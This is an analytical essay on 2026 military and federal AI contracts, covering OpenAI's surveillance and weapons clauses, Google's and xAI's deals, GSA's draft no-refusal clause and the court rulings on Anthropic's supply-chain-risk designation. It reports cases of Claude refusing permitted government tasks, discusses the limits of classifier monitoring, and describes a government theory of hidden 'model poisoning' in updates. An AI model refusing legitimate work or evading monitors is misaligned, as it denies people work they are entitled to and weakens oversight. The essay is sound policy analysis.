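The original surveillance clauses drew immediate criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that legal and policy experts saw a possible gap in the law around large-scale analysis of Americans' data. *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026) argued that Altman had misstated the law. The first version protected only "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this would have left the Pentagon free to use location, web browsing and financial records bought from data brokers. Altman went back to Michael to rework the contract, and told his staff that announcing the deal so quickly had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

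Under the new language, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". According to a second sentence, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberately tracking, surveilling or monitoring them, including with commercially acquired personal information. If Amodei is right that agencies may lawfully buy and analyse such data, this restriction goes beyond existing law more clearly than anything else in the published text. The prohibition is also broader than OpenAI's red line because it leaves out the word "mass".

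The amendment would affect the analyst's request. If the two hundred people are Americans, working out where each of them goes looks like deliberate tracking. The ban can cover their public posts, even though nobody had to buy them, because the word "including" makes purchased data only one example of what it covers. Under the original clauses, the Pentagon could have replied that public posts are not private information.

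The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave some collection of Americans' information outside the prohibition. An analyst who studies a foreign group may collect messages from Americans in contact with it without setting out to monitor them. The analyst with two hundred names may not know which are American. A model might also gather records on Americans that nobody asked for, which was one of Anthropic's worries. Some such qualification is hard to avoid, since foreign intelligence work often picks up Americans' communications and a strict ban would make each accident a breach. But the published amendment has no rule on what the Pentagon may do with the information afterwards, and such a rule would have closed much of the gap.

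The opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", are also ambiguous. OpenAI can read them as explaining why the ban exists, but a government lawyer might read them as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI's reading is more convincing, because there would be little reason to mention purchased data if the clause covered only illegal surveillance. Its case would be stronger if the second sentence were a separate promise, but that sentence only records what the Pentagon "understands".

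OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA" (the National Security Agency), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. Altman called such an agreement "a follow-on modification", according to Axios. This exclusion is not in the two sentences that OpenAI published as new contract language, so it may be a binding term or only an assurance. It also applies to certain agencies rather than to intelligence work in general. The contract still has a clause on "intelligence activities", which suggests that other parts of the department may use the models for some of them. The two sides could lift the exclusion by signing a modification that the public might never see.

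When Axios published the amendment, its sources said nobody had formally signed it. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The amendment does show that the Pentagon could accept a written limit on purchased data, at least from a company that had already agreed to "all lawful purposes".

### Does the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

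OpenAI says that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons under this contract because such weapons would need edge deployment. The engineering argument is sound, because a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link cannot depend on a model in a distant data centre. If OpenAI never delivers its weights to the field, nobody can build its model into the drone.

However, a model can direct a weapon from a distance. A model in the cloud could receive video from a drone, pick out a vehicle and send back its coordinates, and simple software on board could then fly the drone into it. If no person approved the strike, the system as a whole would have selected and attacked a target without a human, even though OpenAI's model never left the data centre. Such a system would be slow and would fail if it lost the link, but that may not matter much against a building or a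 parked truck.

Both parts of such a system may already exist separately. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report on fully autonomous drones guided by machine learning software, and a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in Iran. Neither report involves OpenAI or is evidence that anyone has combined the two. The safety stack and the contract, which includes a condition about human control, would stop the Pentagon from combining them with an OpenAI model. Cloud deployment makes some autonomous weapons impossible and others less practical, a useful limit but a smaller one than OpenAI claims.

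### What the classifiers could verify

OpenAI also says its architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". A classifier could detect some violations, such as a request to profile thousands of named Americans or a rapid stream of automated requests for target coordinates.

Others depend on facts outside the conversation. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what happens after the model answers, and coordinates in its answer look the same whether an officer reviews them or a program sends them straight to a drone. In surveillance, it matters who the people are and where the data came from, but an analyst can paste in a table of movements that shows neither. The contract's legal wording makes this harder, because a classifier applying the original clauses would have to judge whether monitoring was "unconstrained", or whether a department policy required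 human control in a particular case.

Cleared staff might supply the missing context, which is perhaps the best reason to have them. An engineer working alongside a unit could know that nobody checks the target lists. But the contract papers that The Intercept obtained describe the engineers' job as helping government employees install and use the system, including in combatant commands and theatres of war. It would be awkward for someone sent to make a unit more effective to report it for a breach. The safety researchers might be better placed to do so, depending on how much they can see. OpenAI could reasonably claim that its arrangement will detect some breaches and deter others, but verifying that nobody crosses the red lines would take much more information about what the military does with the model's answers.

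### "Safety theater"

The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that Amodei dismissed OpenAI's contract as "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo. He was a competitor whose own deal had just collapsed, so bitterness may have influenced his judgement. The charge is largely fair if he meant the clauses published on 28 February, nearly all of which restrict the Pentagon no further than existing law did. It is much less fair to the technical arrangement. OpenAI's main defence was that running its own safeguards protects the red lines better than a usage policy does. Anthropic had no comparable arrangement on Claude Gov.

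Some OpenAI employees also objected. According to The Next Web's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (2026), they called "all lawful purposes" deliberately ambiguous and thought it might cover exactly the uses that Anthropic had tried to prohibit. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter urging their companies to support Anthropic. The phrase is more broad than ambiguous, and the uncertainty comes from pairing it with red lines that are stricter than the clauses. OpenAI's amendment answered much of this objection on surveillance, but the company published no similar amendment on weapons.

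OpenAI has continued to describe the weapons limit as unconditional. In September its spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects a restriction on any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Either the unpublished parts of the contract contain a stricter ban than the published clause, or OpenAI is publicly describing a broader ban than the Pentagon agreed to. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the relevant contract language.

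OpenAI has been reluctant to publish more. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March, a spokeswoman sent links to Altman's earlier statements. The outlet concluded that OpenAI was asking the public to trust Altman, President Trump and Hegseth to do the right thing.

OpenAI has since argued that oversight should come mainly from public institutions. In principles published in July, it wrote that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the principles cover OpenAI's existing Pentagon work and that the company backs legislation on the highest-risk military uses. In August OpenAI launched an initiative, described in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, to give oversight bodies expertise and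 tools. This is a sensible answer to the secrecy problem, because officials with clearances can examine records that the public cannot, but it will help with this contract only if those officials can see the contract and the logs.

### What has come out since

Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have published anything on how the safety stack has performed on classified networks. Figures on how often it has blocked a request, or any record of the Pentagon objecting to a block, would be good evidence of how much discretion OpenAI has in practice.

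The main disclosure so far came in September, when The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract papers obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. A 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out its entire text. The contract therefore addresses oversight, but the heading does not show who oversees whom. The papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, which is little evidence that their contracts lack one, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

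The same lawsuit produced a document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the phrase appears in an updated contract labelled P00003. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February, three weeks before the classified agreement, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of the contract with that label. OpenAI says the document containing the phrase was an early draft and that it rejected the wording, which the Pentagon then removed. The Pentagon also denies that the phrase is in the final contract.

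The Intercept had asked the government only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then hours later told the outlet to disregard that confirmation while the Pentagon investigated. OpenAI's explanation may well be correct, but outsiders cannot check it without the final text.

A request for fewer refusals can be legitimate, as the CDC's trouble with Claude showed. But trained refusals are separate from the safety stack, so OpenAI could train a model to refuse far less and still truthfully claim full control of the stack. Its commitment not to supply "non-safety trained" models rules out a model with no safety training, but does not specify how much of that training a military version would keep.

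## Google, xAI and the draft federal procurement clause: the government's say over safeguards

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. According to press reports, Google also promised to help change its filters when the government asks, which would give the government more say over safeguards than OpenAI's contract does. A month earlier the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government can buy from, proposed a similar rule for civilian purchases. Its draft would have barred AI systems from refusing a request because of a vendor's policies.

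### Google's classified agreement

Google has confirmed little about its deal with the Pentagon. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said it was proud to support national security alongside other AI and cloud companies and remained committed to a consensus against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". According to *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), a source familiar with the deal confirmed to Axios that it allows "all lawful use". Tom's Hardware describes the deal as an amendment to an existing contract and gives the wording as "any lawful government purpose".

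The terms on safeguards come from a single news report, by The Information. One reportedly requires Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". Another, as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Several outlets repeated these terms, but the closest thing to independent confirmation is a post by Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that Google "affirms it can't veto usage" and "commits to modify safety filters at government request". Turner had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, so he may have known its terms, or he may have been relying on the same report. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained did not include Google's classified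 agreement.

The phrase "settings and filters", if reported accurately, most naturally means classifiers and the thresholds at which they block something. It doesn't obviously include trained refusals, so Gemini might still decline a request after Google had loosened every filter. The wording also leaves open whether Google could reject an adjustment it thought dangerous, but Google would not have much of an argument for refusing if it has promised to help on request and disclaimed a veto.

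If the Pentagon analyst with two hundred names used Gemini and a filter blocked the request, the Pentagon could ask Google to relax the filter, whereas OpenAI claims "full discretion" over that decision. Google might object that the profiles amount to domestic mass surveillance, but the reported contract language says only that the system should not serve that purpose. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight" could also apply to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, an officer supervising the analyst might be enough to permit the profiles. Turner called the language "aspirational" and said it contained no legal restrictions.

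The Pentagon has sensible reasons to want adjustable filters. A filter meant for the general public might block detailed questions about explosives, which would make the model useless to a bomb disposal unit. The unit knows its questions are routine and shouldn't have to persuade Google of this each time. But the reported term doesn't distinguish between correcting a false alarm and removing protection against a use that Google says it opposes.

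Google can still choose which projects to join. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. But declining a project gives Google no say over how the Pentagon uses a general-purpose model after delivery. Many employees wanted firmer limits. More than 600 people in Google's AI and cloud divisions signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai amid internal opposition to classified military work, according to eWeek.

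### xAI and the other vendors

Elon Musk's company xAI had reached its own classified agreement in February, a few days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. A defence official confirmed the deal to Axios, whose article *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for its Grok model. Until then, Claude had been the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so the agreement gave the Pentagon an alternative just as it was threatening to drop Anthropic. But officials considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude and admitted that replacing Claude would be difficult, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*.

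xAI's acceptance of "all lawful use" settles what the Pentagon may do with Grok but not who runs the safeguards. xAI might operate its own classifiers, hand them to the Pentagon, or supply none, and its published terms don't specify which. The Blaze quotes xAI as promising "government-optimized foundation models" in connection with its work for the GenAI.mil platform. This could mean models with fewer refusals, but it could equally mean models suited to government data and tasks.

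Other vendors soon followed. A summary on FeedBagel's aggregator page *xAI's Grok AI Model Approved for Use in Pentagon Classified Systems* lists seven companies with classified deals: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and Reflection. The Decoder counted eight. Little is public about safeguards in the newer agreements, so they can only be inferred from what the companies usually sell. Microsoft and Amazon run clouds, and a cloud provider can operate its own checks, as Amazon does on Bedrock. Nvidia and Reflection are associated with open-weight models. If they supply those for the Pentagon to run itself, the Pentagon controls the safeguards even without a clause about filters.

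Having several vendors also gives the Pentagon some control that no contract mentions. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. If one model refuses a task, an analyst with access to several can try another, so a developer's refusal limits the Pentagon only if the other models refuse too.

### The draft clause for civilian agencies

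GSA shared its draft with industry on 6 March, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. GSA had also ended the agreement through which agencies could buy Claude, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026). But the draft may not have been a reaction to that dispute. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that it read like something GSA had been working on for a while (*GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*).

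The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though this rule would not have required anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

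Other provisions would have moved each of the four powers over safeguards towards the government:

- The clause overrode any conflicting vendor policy, so a vendor could not set limits through its usual terms.
- A vendor had to report within seven days any change that materially weakened safety guardrails or behavioural constraints "impacting lawful usage".
- "Eyes off" rules barred the vendor's staff from reviewing government data except where strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to incidents. Monitoring for misuse might not have qualified.
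- The government could suspend use until the vendor fixed performance problems, but the vendor could not revoke the licence.

The irrevocable licence would have particularly weakened developers' contractual control. A developer would have had trouble cutting off an agency over a lawful use that broke the developer's usage policy, because the clause overrode the policy and the developer could not withdraw the licence. The draft also made the main contractor responsible for the developer's compliance, so a reseller would have had to answer for how a model it didn't build behaved.

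A less noticeable provision softened these terms by letting an agency and vendor agree, when the agency placed an order, to revise several parts of the clause, including the licence and the ban on refusals. An agency that valued a developer's safeguards could have kept them. But the draft gave the agency control by default, and the vendor would have needed its agreement to regain any.

### Reasons and objections

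GSA's draft makes most sense as an attempt to get predictable tools. Thousands of offices buy through GSA, and few could negotiate separately with every developer over what its model will answer. ExecutiveGov describes the licence as letting agencies use AI flexibly across their missions after buying it. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) gives a similar reason for the ban on refusals, which is that the government should get what it pays for, whatever commercial or political risks worry the vendor. GSA might want to avoid trouble like the CDC's with Claude.

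Hegseth's objection to private policy-making applies to civilian agencies too. The March draft would have kept legal limits but removed the additional ones the developer chose.

The draft never defined "discretionary policies", so it was unclear which safeguards the clause would remove. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) read the ban as affecting filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is in use, to the extent that they go beyond what the law requires. That could include the many safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons that developers adopt voluntarily. It is also unclear whether a developer would breach the clause by telling a model to decline tasks it performs unreliably. That instruction is discretionary, but a refusal may be better for the agency than a confident wrong answer.

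Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objects that vendors cannot cleanly separate or disable safety behaviour that comes from training. The draft partly addresses this by not requiring vendors to retrain their models, but that makes the rule puzzling, because it forbids refusals that come from training without requiring the most obvious remedy. The vendor might try different instructions or offer another model, and the agency could suspend use if neither worked.

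Filters raise a different problem because they respond to the content of a request, while its legality often depends on its purpose. A security team at a civilian agency may lawfully ask a model to write an exploit to test the agency's network. An employee at the same agency might send an identical request to attack someone else. If the vendor disables the filter to allow the first request, it also allows the second. Account rules could give the security team wider access, but the draft contained no such distinction. This seems to me the best practical objection to the ban, since even an agency that wants only lawful uses would lose protection against misuse by its own staff.

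Contractors also objected to how GSA introduced the clause. GSA put it in a routine update to its main purchasing programme and allowed two weeks for comments. One consultant with nearly 20 years' experience told FedScoop that she had never seen a change this large made that way. Kelsey Hayes, a government contracts lawyer, called the attempt to put the government's preferences above commercial terms "jaw-dropping". The process weakened the democratic case for the draft, because an agency that objects to companies making public policy through their terms of service should be reluctant to make policy through a contract update. GSA extended the deadline to 3 April and later held a second round of comments.

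Civil society groups were more worried about the government influencing what models say. The draft required vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles" from a July 2025 executive order, and named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. It also let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" using benchmarks it did not have to disclose. An agency with these powers could push a developer to change a model's answers as well as remove its refusals. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the government should test for bias but objected that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

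### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA published a much narrower draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft replaced the licence for any lawful purpose with one limited to the work defined in the contract or order, and to the commercially available features and functions needed for that work. A developer can therefore argue that the agency bought the commercial product as it was, including its ordinary safeguards.

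Some in the industry still objected to the redraft. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but wanted a clearer scope and lighter duties. It also argued that the clause imposed unworkable obligations on developers of open-weight models. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections, including to the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

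On 28 September GSA issued a final version of the clause as a class deviation, which lets it use the clause before completing formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause came into force on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and that officials may add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note from the law firm Wiley, says the clause is scheduled to be added to GSA's main purchasing programme on 6 November. Formal rulemaking is due to follow, with another chance for public comment.

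The final clause drops most of the language about "unbiased AI principles" and asks vendors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said this left less opportunity for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to coerce a vendor (Will, 2026). The government keeps its right to test models for ideological content. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it can also now suspend use "at any time", whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance issues.

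The fate of the ban on refusals is less clear. Mondaq lists a "no refusals" requirement among the obligations that survived in June, but neither Crowell & Moring's detailed summary of the same draft nor Will's account of the final clause mentions one. The government may have dropped the ban along with the broad licence, which would be a substantial retreat. But the final clause still overrides all of a contractor's commercial agreements where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

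### When a model refuses a lawful request

The arrangements differ most clearly when the government makes a request that the law permits and the model or a filter turns it down.

| Arrangement | Relevant terms | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Contractual prohibitions; no developer access after delivery | Anthropic decides whether to supply a retrained model; the Pentagon can use another vendor |
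| OpenAI's Pentagon contract | "All lawful purposes"; OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety stack | OpenAI for its classifiers, by its own account |
| Google's Pentagon contract, as reported | Google helps adjust settings and filters on request and has no veto | The Pentagon for filters; unclear for trained refusals |
| xAI's Pentagon contract | "All lawful use" | Unclear; terms on safeguards are not public |
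| GSA's March draft | No refusals based on discretionary policies; no duty to retrain | The agency for filters; the vendor for the model's weights |
| GSA's final clause | Clause overrides vendor terms; agency can suspend use at any time | The agency can stop using the model; the vendor's duty to remove the block is unclear |

Google's reported terms and the March draft give the government the most control, but mainly over filters. Neither clearly lets it make a developer retrain a model already supplied. A developer that wanted to protect a red line under such terms would therefore have a reason to train the model to refuse instead of relying on a classifier. That could be bad for both sides, because jailbreaks can defeat trained refusals, and if the model wrongly refused an agency's legitimate request, retraining it would take longer than adjusting a filter.

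The government can avoid this problem by specifying the model's behaviour before it buys. The "minimal refusal rates" wording in the disputed OpenAI document would have done this. If a developer accepted such a requirement, a later promise to adjust its filters would be much less necessary. For a customer that buys new models every few months, the specification for the next model may matter more than rights over the current one.

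## The court rulings on whether a vendor's restrictions are a supply chain risk

A government that dislikes a developer's restrictions can buy a different model. In March 2026 Secretary Hegseth went further and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. The designations also kept contractors from using Claude in work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged them in two different courts. A trial judge in California threw out the first designation in August, but in September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the second. It held that a developer can create a supply chain risk by training its model to refuse certain tasks, even if it does so openly and for good reasons.

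### The two statutes

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, because it worried that a globalised IT industry had left the Pentagon open to attacks on its systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system in order to spy on it or degrade it. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the people it had in mind as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The secretary can exclude a risky supplier from contracts and subcontracts that involve national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops.

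The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it applies to "any person" who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" the design or operation of certain information technology. The earlier law uses "an adversary" instead of "any person", and "subvert" instead of "manipulate". The 2018 definition also uses "manipulate" to describe the effect on the product.

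Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March. Under section 4713 he found that leaving Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk" and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also found the matter urgent, which allowed him to act before hearing from Anthropic. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in the department's work.

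Anthropic sued over both designations on 9 March. Challenges to a section 4713 decision go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, while the section 3252 case began before a trial judge in San Francisco.

### Judge Lin's judgment

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the section 3252 designation. She also ruled against Hegseth's declaration that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that the declaration had no basis in statute. Lin ruled against most of the agencies that had carried out President Trump's order to stop using the company's products as well.

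Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's contract terms gave it an "operational veto" and that this alone met the definition in section 3252. Lin disagreed because she read the statute as aimed at hacks and other covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The distinction makes practical sense, since a customer who knows a supplier's restrictions can go elsewhere, which is not possible with sabotage that depends on the customer not knowing.

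The government therefore needed some reason to think Anthropic might commit sabotage, and the reason it gave changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the summer the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They now called the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might hide a harmful change in a future version.

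The first theory failed because Anthropic had no access to Claude Gov after delivery. The second is harder to rule out, but Lin pointed out that many defence IT vendors could slip something harmful into an update. The Pentagon also decides when to deploy a new Claude model. It had audited its existing Anthropic software and did not claim to have found anything malicious.

That left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic. The Pentagon distrusted the company because it had insisted on its terms, asked about the use of Claude in one operation and criticised the department in public. In Lin's view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by being stubborn or asking probing questions. If that were enough, the secretary could designate any company he found difficult, and the statute would hardly limit him.

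Lin gave little weight to the CDC's trouble with the commercial version of Claude. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even careless, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem.

Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters to committees discussed no such measures. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Lin concluded that the official reasons looked like a pretext. She also noted that the government had since discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model that the company was offering for cyber defence,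 which would be odd if officials feared that Anthropic would sabotage its software.

### Retaliation and due process

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. The government argued that statements connected to a contract negotiation were not protected speech, and that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Lin rejected both arguments. Anthropic was talking about how far the state should use powerful AI, which is a matter of public concern. Its restrictions had been in place for two years without causing trouble, and nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one factor that had raised the risk.

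Courts give the government more freedom to respond to speech when it is choosing its own employees and contractors. Lin held that this freedom did not apply here, because telling every agency and every military contractor to shun a company goes far beyond choosing a supplier. She added that the government would have lost even with that freedom.

She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's due process clause by publicly labelling Anthropic a danger and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. A hearing might well have made a difference, since the main risk in Michael's memorandum rested on a mistake about how Claude Gov worked, which Anthropic could have corrected in a letter.

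Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important AI vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to avoid depending on Claude. But section 3252 requires a risk of hostile acts, and a vendor can be a poor choice for a military without being hostile to it. Thayer's concern fits better under section 4713, if that law covers suppliers who mean no harm.

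### The appeals court's reading of "manipulate"

The D.C. Circuit had shown some sympathy for the government before it ruled. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the May hearing, two of the three judges focused on the technology itself. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model is "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

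Katsas and Rao formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. Katsas, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes what the product does. He held that this is manipulating the product's design and operation in the ordinary English sense, and that no bad motive is required because people can manipulate something without meaning harm. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as writing that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that he called the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a mere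 risk.

According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), it was enough for the court that Anthropic had trained Claude Gov and could in theory supply updates. The court did not need the government's abandoned claim that Anthropic could interfere with the model after delivery. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused tasks for the government, although Anthropic later resolved those problems.

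Such refusals matter much more under Katsas's reading, which depends on whether Anthropic can change what the product will do, than under Lin's, which depends on whether the company is hostile. A refusal that Anthropic promptly fixes is hardly evidence of hostility, but the refusal and the fix both show that the company can change what the product will do.

Katsas still had to connect the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to Claude's design, because the prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare were contract terms, which do not change how software behaves. He wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might later design Claude to refuse functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". This is a more plausible fear than poisoning. Anthropic already trains some refusals into its models, and a company that would rather lose the Pentagon's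 business than permit a certain use might well train its next model to refuse it. But the word "deems" leaves it largely to the department to decide what the contract authorises, which was the point in dispute.

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contracts in the usual way, without labeling the company a threat. Katsas accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break", because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. He also doubted that the label had done much damage, because Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. He thought that ending the contracts while voicing the same security concerns would have hurt the company's reputation just as much.

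The valuation is weaker evidence than it looks. Lin had dismissed similar evidence about Anthropic's revenue because the growth came after her preliminary injunction in March had blocked most of the government's measures. The government's better argument was that ending its own contracts would not have kept Claude out of products that other contractors built for the government. Lin had replied that Michael never mentioned this in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already seemed to deal with risky subcontractors.

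The appeals court also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the government had a legitimate need to move quickly. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause. The Pentagon had never punished Anthropic during its years of public advocacy, and had kept negotiating even after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI.

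### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority read "manipulate" far too broadly. The word comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. Courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the others listed, so she would have limited "or otherwise manipulate" to deliberate subversion or deception. If any intentional change to a product counted, Congress would not have needed to mention sabotage or malice.

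She warned that under the majority's reading the government could designate any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing restrictions officials dislike, even if the restrictions are lawful and applied in good faith.

Henderson probably has the better reading, though the question is close enough for reasonable judges to disagree. The majority's reading has some support in the text, since Congress could have reused the words "adversary" and "subvert" from the 2010 law but chose different ones. But "any person" only widens the group of people who might do the manipulating, for example to include a dishonest employee at an American supplier, and doesn't settle what kind of act counts. "Manipulate" is also a common word for tampering, and it would be strange for Congress to extend a law about sabotage to ordinary product design by changing one verb.

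### Why the courts disagreed

The two rulings are compatible on the meaning of "supply chain risk". Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, where the reference to an adversary suggests hostile intent. But the different statutes do not explain the constitutional rulings, because the same First and Fifth Amendments apply in both courts.

The rulings differ partly because Lin was judging a broader set of actions, including the president's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, both full of insults about the company's ideology. She also admitted as evidence an email in which Michael told Anthropic, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, that a deal was "very close." The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld applies only to the Pentagon's systems and work for the Pentagon, and it is much easier to see as a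 response to a failed negotiation.

The judges also drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's history. The company had spoken publicly about AI safety and kept its contractual restrictions for years without suffering for either. Katsas thought the lack of consequences for its speech suggested that speech was not the problem, while Lin reasoned the same way about the restrictions.

Hegseth's ultimatum in February supports Katsas's view. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted the clause, so it seems the company could have avoided the designation by accepting, whatever it said in public. In the April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), all three appeals judges had already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation.

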